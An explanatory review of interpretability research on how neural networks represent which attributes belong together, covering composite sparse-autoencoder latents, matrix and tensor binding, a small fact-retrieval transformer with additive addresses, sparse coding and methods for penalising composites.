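# Alternatives to composite latents for representing bound features: subspaces, manifolds, products and separate binding components

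## What binding is and why flat dictionaries produce composite latents

Binding is the representation of which attribute belongs to which thing. A picture of a red square next to a blue circle contains red, square, blue and circle, but it also pairs red with the square and blue with the circle. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied how brains keep track of such pairings since at least the 1980s. Artificial neural networks need to do the same to answer questions such as what colour the square is, or which of two people in a story lives in Paris.

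The problem matters in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, because researchers there rely heavily on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder describes a network's internal state as a short list of active features, and a plain list of attributes doesn't record which ones belong together. Sparse autoencoders often contain a single entry for "red square" where one would have hoped for separate entries for "red" and "square". The combined entry records the pairing, but this approach needs a new entry for each combination. Researchers have proposed several other structures that would represent the pairing separately or with fewer entries, and whether networks use any of them is largely an experimental question.

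### Activations, flat dictionaries, probes and patches

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, handles its input in layers. At each layer it computes one vector of numbers for every token, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a patch of an image. That vector is the activation. Much interpretability work starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation $x$ is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions:

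$$x \approx \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Each direction $v_i$ stands for a property of the input ("is red", "mentions a cat"), and all but a few of the weights $a_i$ are zero. There can be more directions than dimensions because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many nearly orthogonal vectors.

Nobody knows these directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder estimates them from a large sample of activations. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, an encoder turns the activation into $m$ strengths and a decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation:

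$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}$$

Each of the $m$ units is a latent. Column $i$ of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction, $f_i(x)$ is its strength on this input, and the function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

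The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that use many latents, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Early versions take $S$ to be the sum of the strengths (the L1 norm). TopK versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths, while JumpReLU versions give each latent a learned threshold and penalise the number of latents that pass it. In a 2023 report in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers trained such dictionaries, with 512 to 131,072 latents, on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. All these versions are flat, meaning that the output is a sum of single directions and nothing in the equations relates one latent to another.

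Two other common tools are linear probes and activation patching. A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains, using labels, to read some property off activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network has a feature for it. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, illustrates this with an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Suppose a layer has one neuron for each pair of colour and shape and no neuron for any colour alone. A linear probe for "red" will succeed by adding up the red-square neuron, the red-circle neuron and so on, though it would be odd to say that the layer has a "red" feature. In activation patching, a researcher tests whether an activation affects the output by replacing or editing it while the model runs.

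### Why a sum loses the pairing

Give each of four concepts its own coordinate: red is $(1,0,0,0)$, blue is $(0,1,0,0)$, square is $(0,0,1,0)$ and circle is $(0,0,0,1)$. Represent an object by adding its concepts and a scene by adding its objects. Then

$$\text{red square} + \text{blue circle} = (1,0,1,0) + (0,1,0,1) = (1,1,1,1)$$

$$\text{red circle} + \text{blue square} = (1,0,0,1) + (0,1,1,0) = (1,1,1,1).$$

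The two scenes have the same vector, whatever the four vectors are, because addition ignores order and grouping. The sum doesn't preserve which features were paired, so no probe, however powerful, and no dictionary, however large, can use it to tell the scenes apart.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses the distinction using two codes. The feature code $F$ of a scene is a list of zeros and ones that records which features are present anywhere in it. The object code $O$ records which objects are present, where an object is a particular combination of features. Our two scenes have the same feature code but different object codes. Binding information in a representation $Z$ is the mutual information $I(O;Z)$, the number of bits that $Z$ gives about the object code, and $I(O;Z \mid F)$ is the part that remains once the features are known. *How can embedding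 models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) instead defines binding by behaviour. A model binds if it ranks the concepts in a scene above absent concepts and the objects in the scene above absent combinations. A model that stored only the sum above would meet the first condition but not the second.

### A latent for each combination

The obvious fix is to give every combination its own unit. With units for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, in that order, the first scene becomes $(1,0,0,1)$ and the second $(0,1,1,0)$. As Olah notes, this kind of code can represent any set of objects at once. In a dictionary, such a unit is a composite latent.

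Fifty colours and fifty shapes need 100 latents if each part has one, and 2,500 if each combination has one. Adding fifty textures raises these figures to 150 and 125,000. Many of those combinations will be rare in any training set, so a dictionary may never learn latents for them, and it will have none for combinations that never occur. The dictionary also doesn't specify any connection between the latents for "red square" and "red circle", so someone who wants to know what the network does with redness has to collect fifty latents by hand.

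A dictionary describes existing activations, so composite latents can distinguish a red square and a blue circle from a red circle and a blue square only if the network's activations contain something extra for each pairing. If the network just adds concept vectors, the direction of a "red square" latent is $v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{square}}$, and the red-square and blue-circle directions sum to the same vector as the red-circle and blue-square directions. Finding a composite latent is therefore weak evidence about binding. The latent may reflect a conjunction that the network computes, or it may come from the way the dictionary was trained.

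### Why sparsity favours composites

Suppose an activation holds a single red square, $x = v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{square}}$, where the two directions are at right angles and have length one. Part latents reconstruct it with two active units of strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. A composite latent of length one pointing halfway between them reconstructs it just as well with one active unit of strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41. The L1 penalty therefore favours the composite even though the activation holds only one object and so poses no binding problem. Leask and colleagues illustrate the same point with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary may learn six part latents, while a larger one has room for all nine combinations and then needs only one active latent per object instead of two.

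Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, examines how this affects rare features. Suppose a dictionary has three latents for three true features, where features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, and feature 3 is rare. The dictionary can use its third latent for feature 3 or for the combination of 1 and 2. By the arithmetic above, and ignoring the slight shrinking of strengths that an L1 penalty causes, a latent for the combination lowers the loss by $0.59\lambda$ each time the combination occurs, while leaving out feature 3 raises the loss by about $1 - \lambda$ each time that feature occurs. At $\lambda = 0.1$, using the latent for the combination gives a lower total loss once the combination is roughly fifteen times as common as feature 3. Till argues that extra latents do not necessarily help, because features 1 and 2 can co-occur in many different proportions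 and the dictionary can use another latent for each one.

A hard limit on the number of active latents has a related effect. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained a dictionary that could use only 5 latents at a time. The trained dictionary mixed correlated features together and reached a mean squared error of 2.73, while the dictionary of true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. In a smaller version with five features, they started training from the correct dictionary and set the limit only slightly too low (1.8 active latents against a true average of 2), but training still moved away from the correct dictionary. The resulting latents are more like contaminated single features than neat conjunctions such as "red square", but the experiments still show that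 better reconstruction at a given sparsity can mean a worse account of the features.

Dictionaries for real models contain something similar. Leask and colleagues took a dictionary of 49,152 latents for the language model GPT-2 and trained a second, much smaller sparse autoencoder on its decoder directions. The second autoencoder split a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces for science and scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and a few others, including words beginning with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of the pieces picked the original latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. However, the pieces accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so this method failed to break a good deal of each latent into parts.

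Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, suggest that composite latents may give way to elementary ones as dictionaries grow. They imagine someone with a tiny vocabulary who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree", which becomes awkward once a tree appears alone. They prove that, under certain conditions, dictionaries of increasing size recover more of the most common elementary features, and they tested this on two text-embedding models with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match in every larger one. Some broad features disappeared at middle sizes and returned at large ones, but in their main example this no longer happened when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest.

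That seems hard to reconcile with Leask and colleagues' finding of more composition in larger dictionaries. The sparsity setting may explain part of the difference. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, the average number of active latents stayed between about 35 and 44 while dictionary size grew 128-fold, whereas Peng and colleagues raised that number from 32 to 128. The models differ too, so this is a guess. The theory's proponents also acknowledge that no dictionary can separate two features that always occur together.

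Even complete success at this would not solve binding, though. A dictionary that recovered "red", "square", "blue" and "circle" perfectly would give the same four entries for both of our scenes. Removing composite latents therefore brings back the original problem, unless the pairing is represented somewhere else.

### One activation per pair, or one for everything

Transformers often store binding information across the activations at different tokens. In "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London.", the network can add information about Alice to the activation at "Paris" and information about Bob to the activation at "London". Each activation is a plain sum, but the pairings are preserved because the sums are at different tokens. If the cities swap places, both activations change. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) describes a small model that works roughly this way.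 To answer a question, the network still has to find the right token.

When a model instead pools a whole image or sentence into one vector, that vector has to represent every pair, and a sum of concept vectors fails exactly as in the calculation above. A sum of object vectors can work, but only if each object's vector contains a term beyond its concept vectors, such as $w_{\text{red,square}}$ in $v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{square}} + w_{\text{red,square}}$, which is specific to that pairing.

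Huang and colleagues compared how much information about the objects in an image probes could recover from different tokens in DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer. Each image held 18 objects drawn from 8 colours and 8 shapes, which left 39.9 bits of uncertainty about which objects were present. The best probe on the model's single summary token recovered 48.5% of those bits, and a probe with access to all the image-patch tokens recovered 92.2%.

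Huang and colleagues also tested simpler probes on the summary token. After they subtracted what the features alone explain, a linear probe, which can only add weighted coordinates, recovered 0.8% of the binding information. A quadratic probe, which can also multiply pairs of coordinates, recovered 37.9%. So the pooled vector contained pairing information, but almost none of it was available to the linear probe. The researchers caution that their probes measure what can be decoded, and that the model itself may not use that information.

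### Three kinds of mechanism, and what a dictionary would see

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys ways a network might combine feature vectors without losing the relations between them, and sorts most proposals into three classes.

Matrix binding multiplies each item by a matrix that depends on its place, and then adds. The pair $(x, y)$ becomes $r = Ax + By$. Apply this to the coloured shapes, with $A$ for the object on the left and $B$ for the one on the right, and the two scenes no longer coincide. Their vectors differ by

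$$(A - B)(v_{\text{square}} - v_{\text{circle}}),$$

which is generally not zero when $A$ and $B$ are different matrices. If the matrices are random rotations, a simple inner product with $Av_i$ tells whether feature $i$ is present on the left. The attention layers of a transformer do something similar, since they multiply information from other tokens by a matrix before adding it in.

Tensor binding stores the outer product of the two items, $xy^T$, or a compressed version of it, so each pair of features gets its own product. References across tokens leave the items where they are and link them by a pointer to a position or by a shared identifier, like a key shared by two database tables.

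Each of these would cause problems for a flat dictionary, and Wattenberg and Viégas name two. One is feature multiplicity. Under matrix binding with $m$ underlying features, a dictionary is likely to find $2m$ directions, because "red on the left" and "red on the right" have different directions. They call the duplicates among these role-specific latents echo features. Under tensor binding, $m$ features can become $m^2$, so a thousand would become a million.

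Duplicates could also mislead anyone who tries to steer a model. If a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's representation to the current token's, a probe for toxic text might learn the transformed direction, $Av_{\text{tox}}$, and predict well. Subtracting that direction could still have little effect if the model's next word depends mostly on the current token's untransformed $v_{\text{tox}}$.

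The opposite problem is that some relational information never appears in the dictionary. They call this information dark matter. Among a million possible products, most will be too rare to have their own latents. Their example is "inspiring architecture", where each word is common enough but the combination perhaps is not. Identifiers may be even harder to capture, because an identifier only has to match its partner and differ from the rest. Its value could be effectively random from one input to the next, so a method that looks for directions with a stable meaning might find nothing.

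Wattenberg and Viégas present all this as conjecture from idealised cases and call for experiments. They say their three classes are not exhaustive, and a later experiment supports this. *Order by Scale* (2025) reports a small attention-only transformer that stores order in relative magnitudes, in effect as $2x + y$ for one order and $x + 2y$ for the other. A flat dictionary would list the same active latents in both cases, with the order encoded in their strengths, so anyone who read the latents as simply on or off would miss it.

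### Four questions for judging a proposed structure

With so many candidate mechanisms, and with probes and dictionaries that can each mislead, it helps to put the same questions to every proposal.

Whether a model or dictionary reuses parts across combinations has to be measured. If it does, a component for "shovel" should stay active for a yellow shovel. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this with 200 nouns and up to five adjectives in front of each. Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun, and the pattern was broadly the same for a type of dictionary designed to stop specific latents from displacing general ones. In the middle layers of the model studied most closely, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so some of the loss may reflect the model switching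 to other computations.

To test whether a representation handles new combinations of features, a researcher can leave every red triangle out of training and then test on red triangles. A true rule for combining colour with shape should pass this test, but composite latents fail it by construction. The pairing itself must be new. Huang and colleagues tested their probes on images with unseen sets of objects, which guards against memorising whole images. However, they trained a probe for each individual object, so their test does not show that a rule extends to a new pair.

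One test of a binding component is whether editing it changes the model's binding as predicted. If part of an activation encodes which colour goes with the square, then swapping that part between two objects should make the model report the swapped colours, without changing which colours and shapes it reports as present. A drop in accuracy is not enough evidence, since almost any damage to an activation will cause one.

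Methods for finding binding structure differ in whether they need labels. Sparse autoencoders need none, which is much of their appeal. Probes and most patching experiments require the researcher to already know the entities, the attributes and the correct pairs. This works well for testing a hypothesis about binding, but a method that needs a list of colours and shapes in advance, as Huang and colleagues' measure does, cannot discover a kind of pairing that nobody thought to list.

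## A small transformer whose fact addresses are sums, and what a sparse autoencoder finds in it

A dictionary is easier to judge when we already know how the network binds features. For *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, researchers trained a small transformer to retrieve facts, worked out how it did so, and then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations involved. Part of the motivation was a finding by Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, that larger language models mark an entity and its attribute with matching identifier vectors. The researchers wanted to know how a network might construct such a vector.

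### The task and the circuit

Each prompt lists five to eight facts and ends with a question. A fact is an entity, a relation, a value and a comma, in effect "Alice lives-in Paris ,". The question gives only a relation and an entity, "lives-in Alice ?", and the right answer is Paris. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by one of the researchers, explains that the question reverses the order because the model might otherwise have found the answer by continuing a repeated sequence, which is a simpler skill.

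The model's only processing layers are two attention layers with two heads each, and its activations are vectors of 256 numbers. An attention head moves information between tokens. At each token, it assigns weights to the tokens so far and takes the weighted sum of their linearly transformed activations. After training on 16 million samples, the model answered all 8,000 held-out prompts correctly.

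The model first collects the parts of each fact at the comma after it. Before the first layer, the comma's activation contains no information about the fact, and a linear probe for the value scores 1.13%, which is chance for 100 possible values. One of the first layer's two heads then copies in the value, and a probe on its output identifies the value 100% of the time. The other head copies in the entity and the relation, and probes on its output identify each of them, and the pair, 100% of the time. The researchers call this pair the fact's address. The same head also copies the question's relation and entity to the question mark.

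The second layer finds the comma whose address matches the question. Each of its two heads computes a query vector at the question mark and a key vector at every comma, and gives the most weight to the comma whose key has the largest dot product with the query. The value stored at that comma then passes to the output. In both heads, the correct comma had the largest dot product in every test prompt, exceeding the highest wrong one by about 103 on average. Pairing one head's queries with the other head's keys did no better than chance, so each head does its own matching.

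### The address as a sum

A 100% probe score leaves open how the model represents an address. It could have an unrelated vector for every pair of entity and relation, or it could build each address from reusable parts. To find out, the researchers averaged the address head's output over all occurrences of each of the 1,000 pairs, and compared the averages with the formula

$$\text{address}(E, R) \approx \mu + u_E + v_R,$$

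where $\mu$ is a shared mean, $u_E$ depends only on the entity and $v_R$ only on the relation. The formula explained 99.8% of the variance among the 1,000 averages. The cosine similarity between actual and predicted addresses averaged 0.9996 and never fell below 0.9921.

The result is less surprising than it looks, because a first-layer attention head can do little else. Its inputs are the vectors of individual tokens, so if it puts weight $\alpha_E$ on the entity and $\alpha_R$ on the relation, its output is

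$$\alpha_E V x_E + \alpha_R V x_R$$

plus whatever it picks up from other tokens, where $V$ is the head's matrix. The head could depart from the additive formula only by changing its weights according to which entity and relation it meets. An arbitrary vector for every pair was never within its reach. The 99.8% therefore mainly shows that the weights hardly change from pair to pair. It also describes averages, which smooth out any variation between two occurrences of the same pair.

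The researchers used patching experiments to test whether the model uses the address. They placed an address that matched the question on the comma of a different fact, the distractor. With two matching commas in the prompt, the model's output was split between the two values. When the researchers also corrupted the address on the original comma, the model switched to the distractor's value. The difference in logits (the model's raw scores for possible answers) went from −24.46, in favour of the original value, to +24.49, in favour of the distractor. Either gap corresponds to odds of tens of billions to one. This is good evidence that the address controls which value the model retrieves, because damage alone would not have produced such a strong preference for one particular wrong answer.

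But the edit moved whole addresses, so it doesn't test the sum. A better experiment would subtract $u_{\text{Alice}}$ from an address, add $u_{\text{Bob}}$, and check that the fact now answers questions about Bob. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, made similar edits in GPT-2 Small. Their prompts were sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They also described activations as a sum, made up of a mean, a vector for the repeated name, a vector for the other name and a vector for which name comes first. They then swapped one vector for another and compared the model's prediction with its prediction when they substituted an activation from a sentence that really had the new property. The two predictions agreed more than 80%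 of the time at each stage they tested, although for the repeated name the agreement was often high without any edit. So editing additive parts can change a real language model's predictions as intended, at least on a narrow task.

It would also help to know how the small transformer handles a pair that was not in its training data. The test prompts were new, but the researchers do not describe withholding any pairs from training, and with 16 million training samples, each of the 1,000 pairs would have appeared about 100,000 times.

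### Why a sum is enough here

Adding two of these addresses together would lose track of which entity goes with which relation, just as adding the red square and the blue circle lost track of which color goes with which shape. The model never has to add them, because each fact has its own comma, which holds only one entity and one relation. The value sits at the same token, so it needs no label to connect it to the address. The binding component in this model is the token's position in the prompt.

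If the same names can serve as entities and as values, the comma's activation must also encode which name plays which role. The roles can be distinguished because the two heads write through different matrices. This makes the activation a case of the matrix binding that Wattenberg and Viégas describe, with echo features for any name that appears in both roles.

The second layer must find a fact that matches on both entity and relation, and it can also do this with sums. When a query and a key are both sums, their dot product expands into a sum of dot products between their parts. In an idealised version, a matching entity adds $m_E$ to a comma's score and a matching relation adds $m_R$. For the question "lives-in Alice ?", the fact about where Alice lives scores $m_E + m_R$, a fact about where Alice works scores $m_E$, and a fact about where Bob lives scores $m_R$. The full match always scores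 highest, and the attention weights increase its lead. The researchers measured only total scores, so the real breakdown may be less clean, but the task does not require a separate vector for "Alice, lives-in".

### What the autoencoders recovered

A flat dictionary ought to suit this model, since the activations are sums of single directions. The researchers trained two such dictionaries, both BatchTopK autoencoders with 1,024 latents, one on the address head's output at the commas and one on the residual stream there. The residual stream is the full activation after the first layer, so it contains both address and value. BatchTopK keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of activations, here an average of eight per activation. The autoencoders explained 99.9% and 99.7% of the variance, and the model kept its full accuracy when it ran on reconstructed activations.

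To see whether individual latents matched the variables in the circuit, the researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the latent is right when active) with recall (how many true cases it catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

For each entity, relation, value or address, they took the best score any latent achieved, then averaged those scores. The last column below shows the calculated score for a perfect dictionary of separate parts, assuming 100 entities and 10 relations. That is a natural way to get 1,000 pairs, but the actual split isn't in the write-up.

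| Activation | Target | Linear probe | Mean best F1 | Perfect separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address head | Entity | 100% | 0.585 | 1 |
| Address head | Relation | 100% | 0.778 | 1 |
| Residual stream | Value | 100% | 0.958 | 1 |
| Residual stream | Joint address | 100% | 0.195 | about 0.18 |

The gap is most striking for the joint address, which *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* presents as a composed representation that the model uses but the autoencoder does not cleanly expose. The autoencoder's limited width need not cause much of this gap. The residual stream holds 1,000 addresses and 100 values, so 1,024 latents cannot give each its own. But a dictionary could still have perfect latents for all the values and 924 of the addresses, which would give a mean score on addresses of at least 0.92.

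A more serious problem is that even a dictionary that correctly separated entities from relations would score low. Suppose it has one perfect latent per entity and one per relation. Its best latent for "Alice, lives-in" is the Alice latent, which is active in every case of that fact but also for Alice's nine other relations. If the relations are equally common, its precision is 0.1, its recall is 1, and its F1 is about 0.18. The measured 0.195 is close to this, so it isn't evidence that the autoencoder failed. It doesn't show that the autoencoder succeeded either, because a muddled dictionary could also score this low.

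The probe's 100% accuracy also does not mean there should be a latent for each address. A linear probe can score every pair by adding a score for its entity to a score for its relation, and the correct pair will get the highest total. This is the reverse of Thorpe's example, because the probe finds combinations in an activation built from separate parts. The researchers' own additive result implies that the joint address is not a single feature of the model. The write-up is more cautious than the paper and describes the outcome as "not a full dark-matter result".

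### Why the parts came out imperfectly

Neither the autoencoder's width nor the choice of target can explain the low scores for entities and relations, because the model builds its addresses from these parts and about 110 latents would cover them all. An F1 of 0.585 could come from a latent that is active only for the right entity but misses almost 60% of its occurrences, which would suggest that the autoencoder split the entity into several latents, perhaps by relation. It could equally come from a latent that catches every occurrence but has almost 60% of its activations on other entities, which would suggest that the autoencoder merged several entities. Separate figures for precision and recall would distinguish these cases. F1 also treats a latent as either on or off, which can mislead when activation strength carries information, as it does for order in *Order by Scale*.

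The high reconstruction figures are weak evidence that the autoencoder found the true features. In an experiment from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three common types of autoencoder, including BatchTopK, explained 67% to 73% of the variance in artificial activations but recovered almost none of the 3,200 true features.

The number of active latents is a likely cause. An address has two parts and a comma's full activation has three, apart from incidental variation such as the fact's place in the prompt, but the autoencoders used eight latents on average. Having too few active latents is known to cause problems, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that having too many does as well. When they allowed 18 active latents on data with a true average of 11, the autoencoder still learned many correct latents, but others mixed features together. The excess here is proportionally much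 larger. It also removes the usual reason for composite latents, since an autoencoder with six more active latents than an address has parts gains nothing by merging an entity with a relation.

Makelov and colleagues saw two other problems in GPT-2 Small that might apply here. Their autoencoders split a binary property, which of two names comes first, into ten or more latents with no clear meaning. Where two names shared an activation, the autoencoders learned latents for the name with slightly longer vectors and largely missed the other. Shrinking the longer vectors made latents for the other name begin to appear. A difference in length between $u_E$ and $v_R$ could help explain why relations fared better than entities, although there are also fewer relations, so each one appears more often.

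Autoencoders normally seem to score somewhat below probes, even without binding. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features, each a single direction, and its best autoencoder reached an F1 of about 0.88, against 0.974 for supervised probes. It also found that more active latents raised recall and lowered precision. Its scoring differs slightly, but its task was harder in most respects, with four features for every latent and many correlations between features. A score of 0.585 on a far simpler set of parts therefore looks more like the result of a badly chosen setting than a limit of flat dictionaries. An easy check would be to retrain with two or three active latents and compare the learned directions with the $u_E$ and $v_R$ from the additive fit.

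## How far a flat dictionary can be improved without changing its structure

A flat dictionary whose basic form is sound can still work poorly for reasons other than its sparsity setting. The encoder may compute latent strengths inaccurately, training may reward composite latents, and people interpreting the latents may overlook information in their strengths. Researchers have worked on all of these problems, so a structured dictionary should outperform an improved flat one before its gains are attributed to its structure.

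### Solving for the latents input by input

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder computes its latent strengths in one pass, with a matrix multiplication and a threshold. This causes errors when the latents' directions overlap. Suppose $x = 2d_1 + d_2$, where both directions have length one and their dot product is 0.5. An encoder that only took the dot product of $x$ with each direction would give the first latent a strength of $2 + 0.5 = 2.5$ and the second a strength of $1 + 1 = 2$, because each dot product includes part of the other component. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce such errors, but the encoder applies the same weights to every input, and training can tune them only to the combinations in its data.

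Sparse coding, an older method, has no encoder. For each activation separately, it looks for the strengths that solve

$$f^*(x) = \arg\min_f \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - W^{\text{dec}}f\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1.$$

The FISTA algorithm starts with every strength at zero. At each step it compares the current reconstruction with the activation, adjusts all the strengths to reduce the error, shrinks them slightly and sets the smallest to zero. In the example it ends close to the true strengths of 2 and 1, because once the first latent accounts for its part of $x$, less remains for the second. Researchers call the one-pass encoder amortised because most of the computation for inference happens once, during training, and encoding each activation afterwards takes little.

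In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on feature combinations absent from the training data. They built artificial activations from 50 to 10,000 known features, usually with 10 active at a time, and compressed them into fewer dimensions with a random matrix (100 features into 47 dimensions, for example). Feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half during testing. A classifier then used the latents to predict whether feature 1's strength was above 0.5.

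When FISTA had the true dictionary, the classifier was about 97% accurate on the unseen combinations at every size. So a flat dictionary with the right directions works well on new combinations of familiar features. FISTA can also learn a dictionary by alternating between solving for strengths and updating directions. With up to 500 features, this version reached 92%, against 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. The autoencoders' latents had no consistent advantage over the probe.

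The probe's errors have a geometric cause, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues work out for three features in two dimensions. In training, feature 1 appears with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3. In the test, feature 1 appears with feature 3. Suppose the three directions are 120 degrees apart, the first is twice as long as the others, and $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. On the new pairs, a probe that was perfect in training will check whether $z_1 > (1 + z_3)/2$ instead of whether $z_1 > 1/2$. Its accuracy falls to 75%, and all its errors are failures to detect a strong feature 1. More dimensions would help, but a typical language model has only around 4,000. For a million features with 100 active at once, theory suggests that linear recovery needs about 20,000 dimensions and nonlinear recovery about 920.

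Keeping an autoencoder's dictionary and replacing its encoder with FISTA helped surprisingly little. Except at the largest sizes, the correlation between recovered and true strengths was about 0.15 to 0.4 with either the encoder or FISTA, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for dictionaries learned using FISTA. The autoencoders had mostly learned the wrong directions, which better inference cannot correct. A bigger encoder didn't solve the problem either. In the three-feature example, an extra layer made recovery almost perfect on the training pairs, but the autoencoder then assigned every activation from the new pair to one of the training pairs.

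TopK autoencoders were an exception at small sizes. With 100 features, their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA on their dictionary reached a correlation of about 0.87 on unseen combinations, but only about half of the latents their own encoder activated were correct. The encoder looks like the weaker part in this case, which is encouraging for anyone who already has a good TopK dictionary.

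With 5,000 features, neither autoencoders nor FISTA-based learning found the right directions, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning large dictionaries is the main open problem. But their comparison across sizes used only 5,000 training samples with 10 active features each, so each of the 5,000 features appeared only about ten times. In their experiment with 100 features, FISTA-based learning reached a correlation of only about 0.5 with ten appearances per feature, and 0.98 with a hundred. Lack of data may therefore explain much of its failure at scale. It is a weaker explanation for the autoencoders' failure, since in the same experiment they improved little or got worse as the data grew to 100,000 samples.

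On real models the gains are small. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers for eight text-labelling tasks on activations from Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model. Average accuracy was 95.8% with FISTA-based latents, 94.6% with TopK latents and 95.6% with the raw activations. These tasks contain no held-out combinations, so they do not test the advantage that appeared in the artificial data.

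Perfect inference would not solve binding, because it would still return a list of features without showing which ones belong together. Better sparse coding would help most where the network already represents different pairs distinctly, as in the small transformer in *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, whose addresses are sums of reusable parts.

### Penalising composite latents

Sparse coding leaves an incentive to learn composites, because one active latent is still penalized less than two. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) adds a term to the training loss to counteract this. Leask and colleagues had applied a second autoencoder to a finished dictionary to split latents such as the one for Albert Einstein. Levinson builds on this by training both autoencoders together, so that a direction that is easy to split raises the first autoencoder's loss.

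Let $w_i$ be the direction of latent $i$ and $\hat{w}_i$ the second autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The first autoencoder's loss gains the term

$$\lambda_2 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|w_i - \hat{w}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The second autoencoder has 1,800 latents for 20,480 directions, so it cannot give each direction its own latent and has to learn components that many directions share. Training alternates between ten steps for the first autoencoder and five for the second. During those five steps, the second adapts to the changed directions.

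In principle this penalty works as it should, because it is largest for composites that carry no binding information and smaller for those that reflect a real conjunction in the network. Suppose directions have length one, $\sigma^2 = 1$, and the second autoencoder has learned "red" and "square". A composite that is just their sum is reconstructed without error and gets the full penalty of 1. If the composite also contains an equally long component specific to red squares, a third of its squared length remains unexplained and the penalty falls to about 0.72.

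The measured effects are modest. Levinson trained on activations from GPT-2 Large and measured how strongly the on-off patterns of each pair of latents correlate across tokens. The best setting reduced the average size of this correlation by 7.5%. Interpretability was tested automatically by having a language model use a description of a latent to tell real examples from altered ones. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 51.6% of the matched latents improved. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. When GPT-2 ran on reconstructed activations, its prediction loss was 3.1% above normal, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary autoencoder. With a higher penalty, reconstruction error was 13% to 20% higher than in the ordinary autoencoder, and latents co-occurred slightly more.

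The co-occurrence figure may overstate the effect. The ordinary autoencoder in the main comparison had an average correlation of $2.27 \times 10^{-3}$, but four others that Levinson trained to measure random variation averaged about $2.15 \times 10^{-3}$. The reduction relative to those four would be a little over 2%, unless the conditions differed in a way the paper doesn't describe.

Less co-occurrence also doesn't necessarily mean fewer composite latents. If red things are usually square, separate latents for "red" and "square" will often be active together, and merging them into a composite would reduce co-occurrence. The examples don't clearly show composites being split either. In GPT-2, a latent for the word "too" split into separate latents for "too hot" and "me too", and in the larger Gemma 2 9B, a latent for "cookies" split into baking and web browsing. The original latents responded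 to either of two meanings, whereas a composite latent responds to two properties together. One of the new latents responds to "too" meaning excess when the context also involves regret or a bad outcome, which seems more like a composite than the latent it replaced. MetaSAE may well produce cleaner latents, but the evidence doesn't show that it breaks up composites, and Levinson did not test it on binding.

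### Relations in the strength of a latent

A flat dictionary can also carry information beyond which latents are active. For example, the small transformer in *Order by Scale* in effect encodes order as $2x + y$ or $x + 2y$. Attention can easily produce such a code because an attention head already computes weighted sums of the tokens it reads.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) describes autoencoders trained on this toy model. In one autoencoder, the strength of a single latent tracked how much more the model attended to the first item than to the second, with a correlation of 0.807. This is more convenient than having to compare a pair of strengths. For 98% of the latents, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value. Scaling that single latent made the model swap 49.8% of all its outputs, and 77.8% of those where the latent was active.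 This is a good causal test because the edit produced a specific predicted change.

Multiplying a zero strength leaves it at zero, so every swap must have happened where the latent was active. The two percentages imply that it was active for about 64% of outputs. That is a very high rate for a supposedly sparse latent, yet the latent still cannot carry the order for more than a third of outputs. The figures come from one autoencoder, so they show that training can produce such a latent but not how reliably it does.

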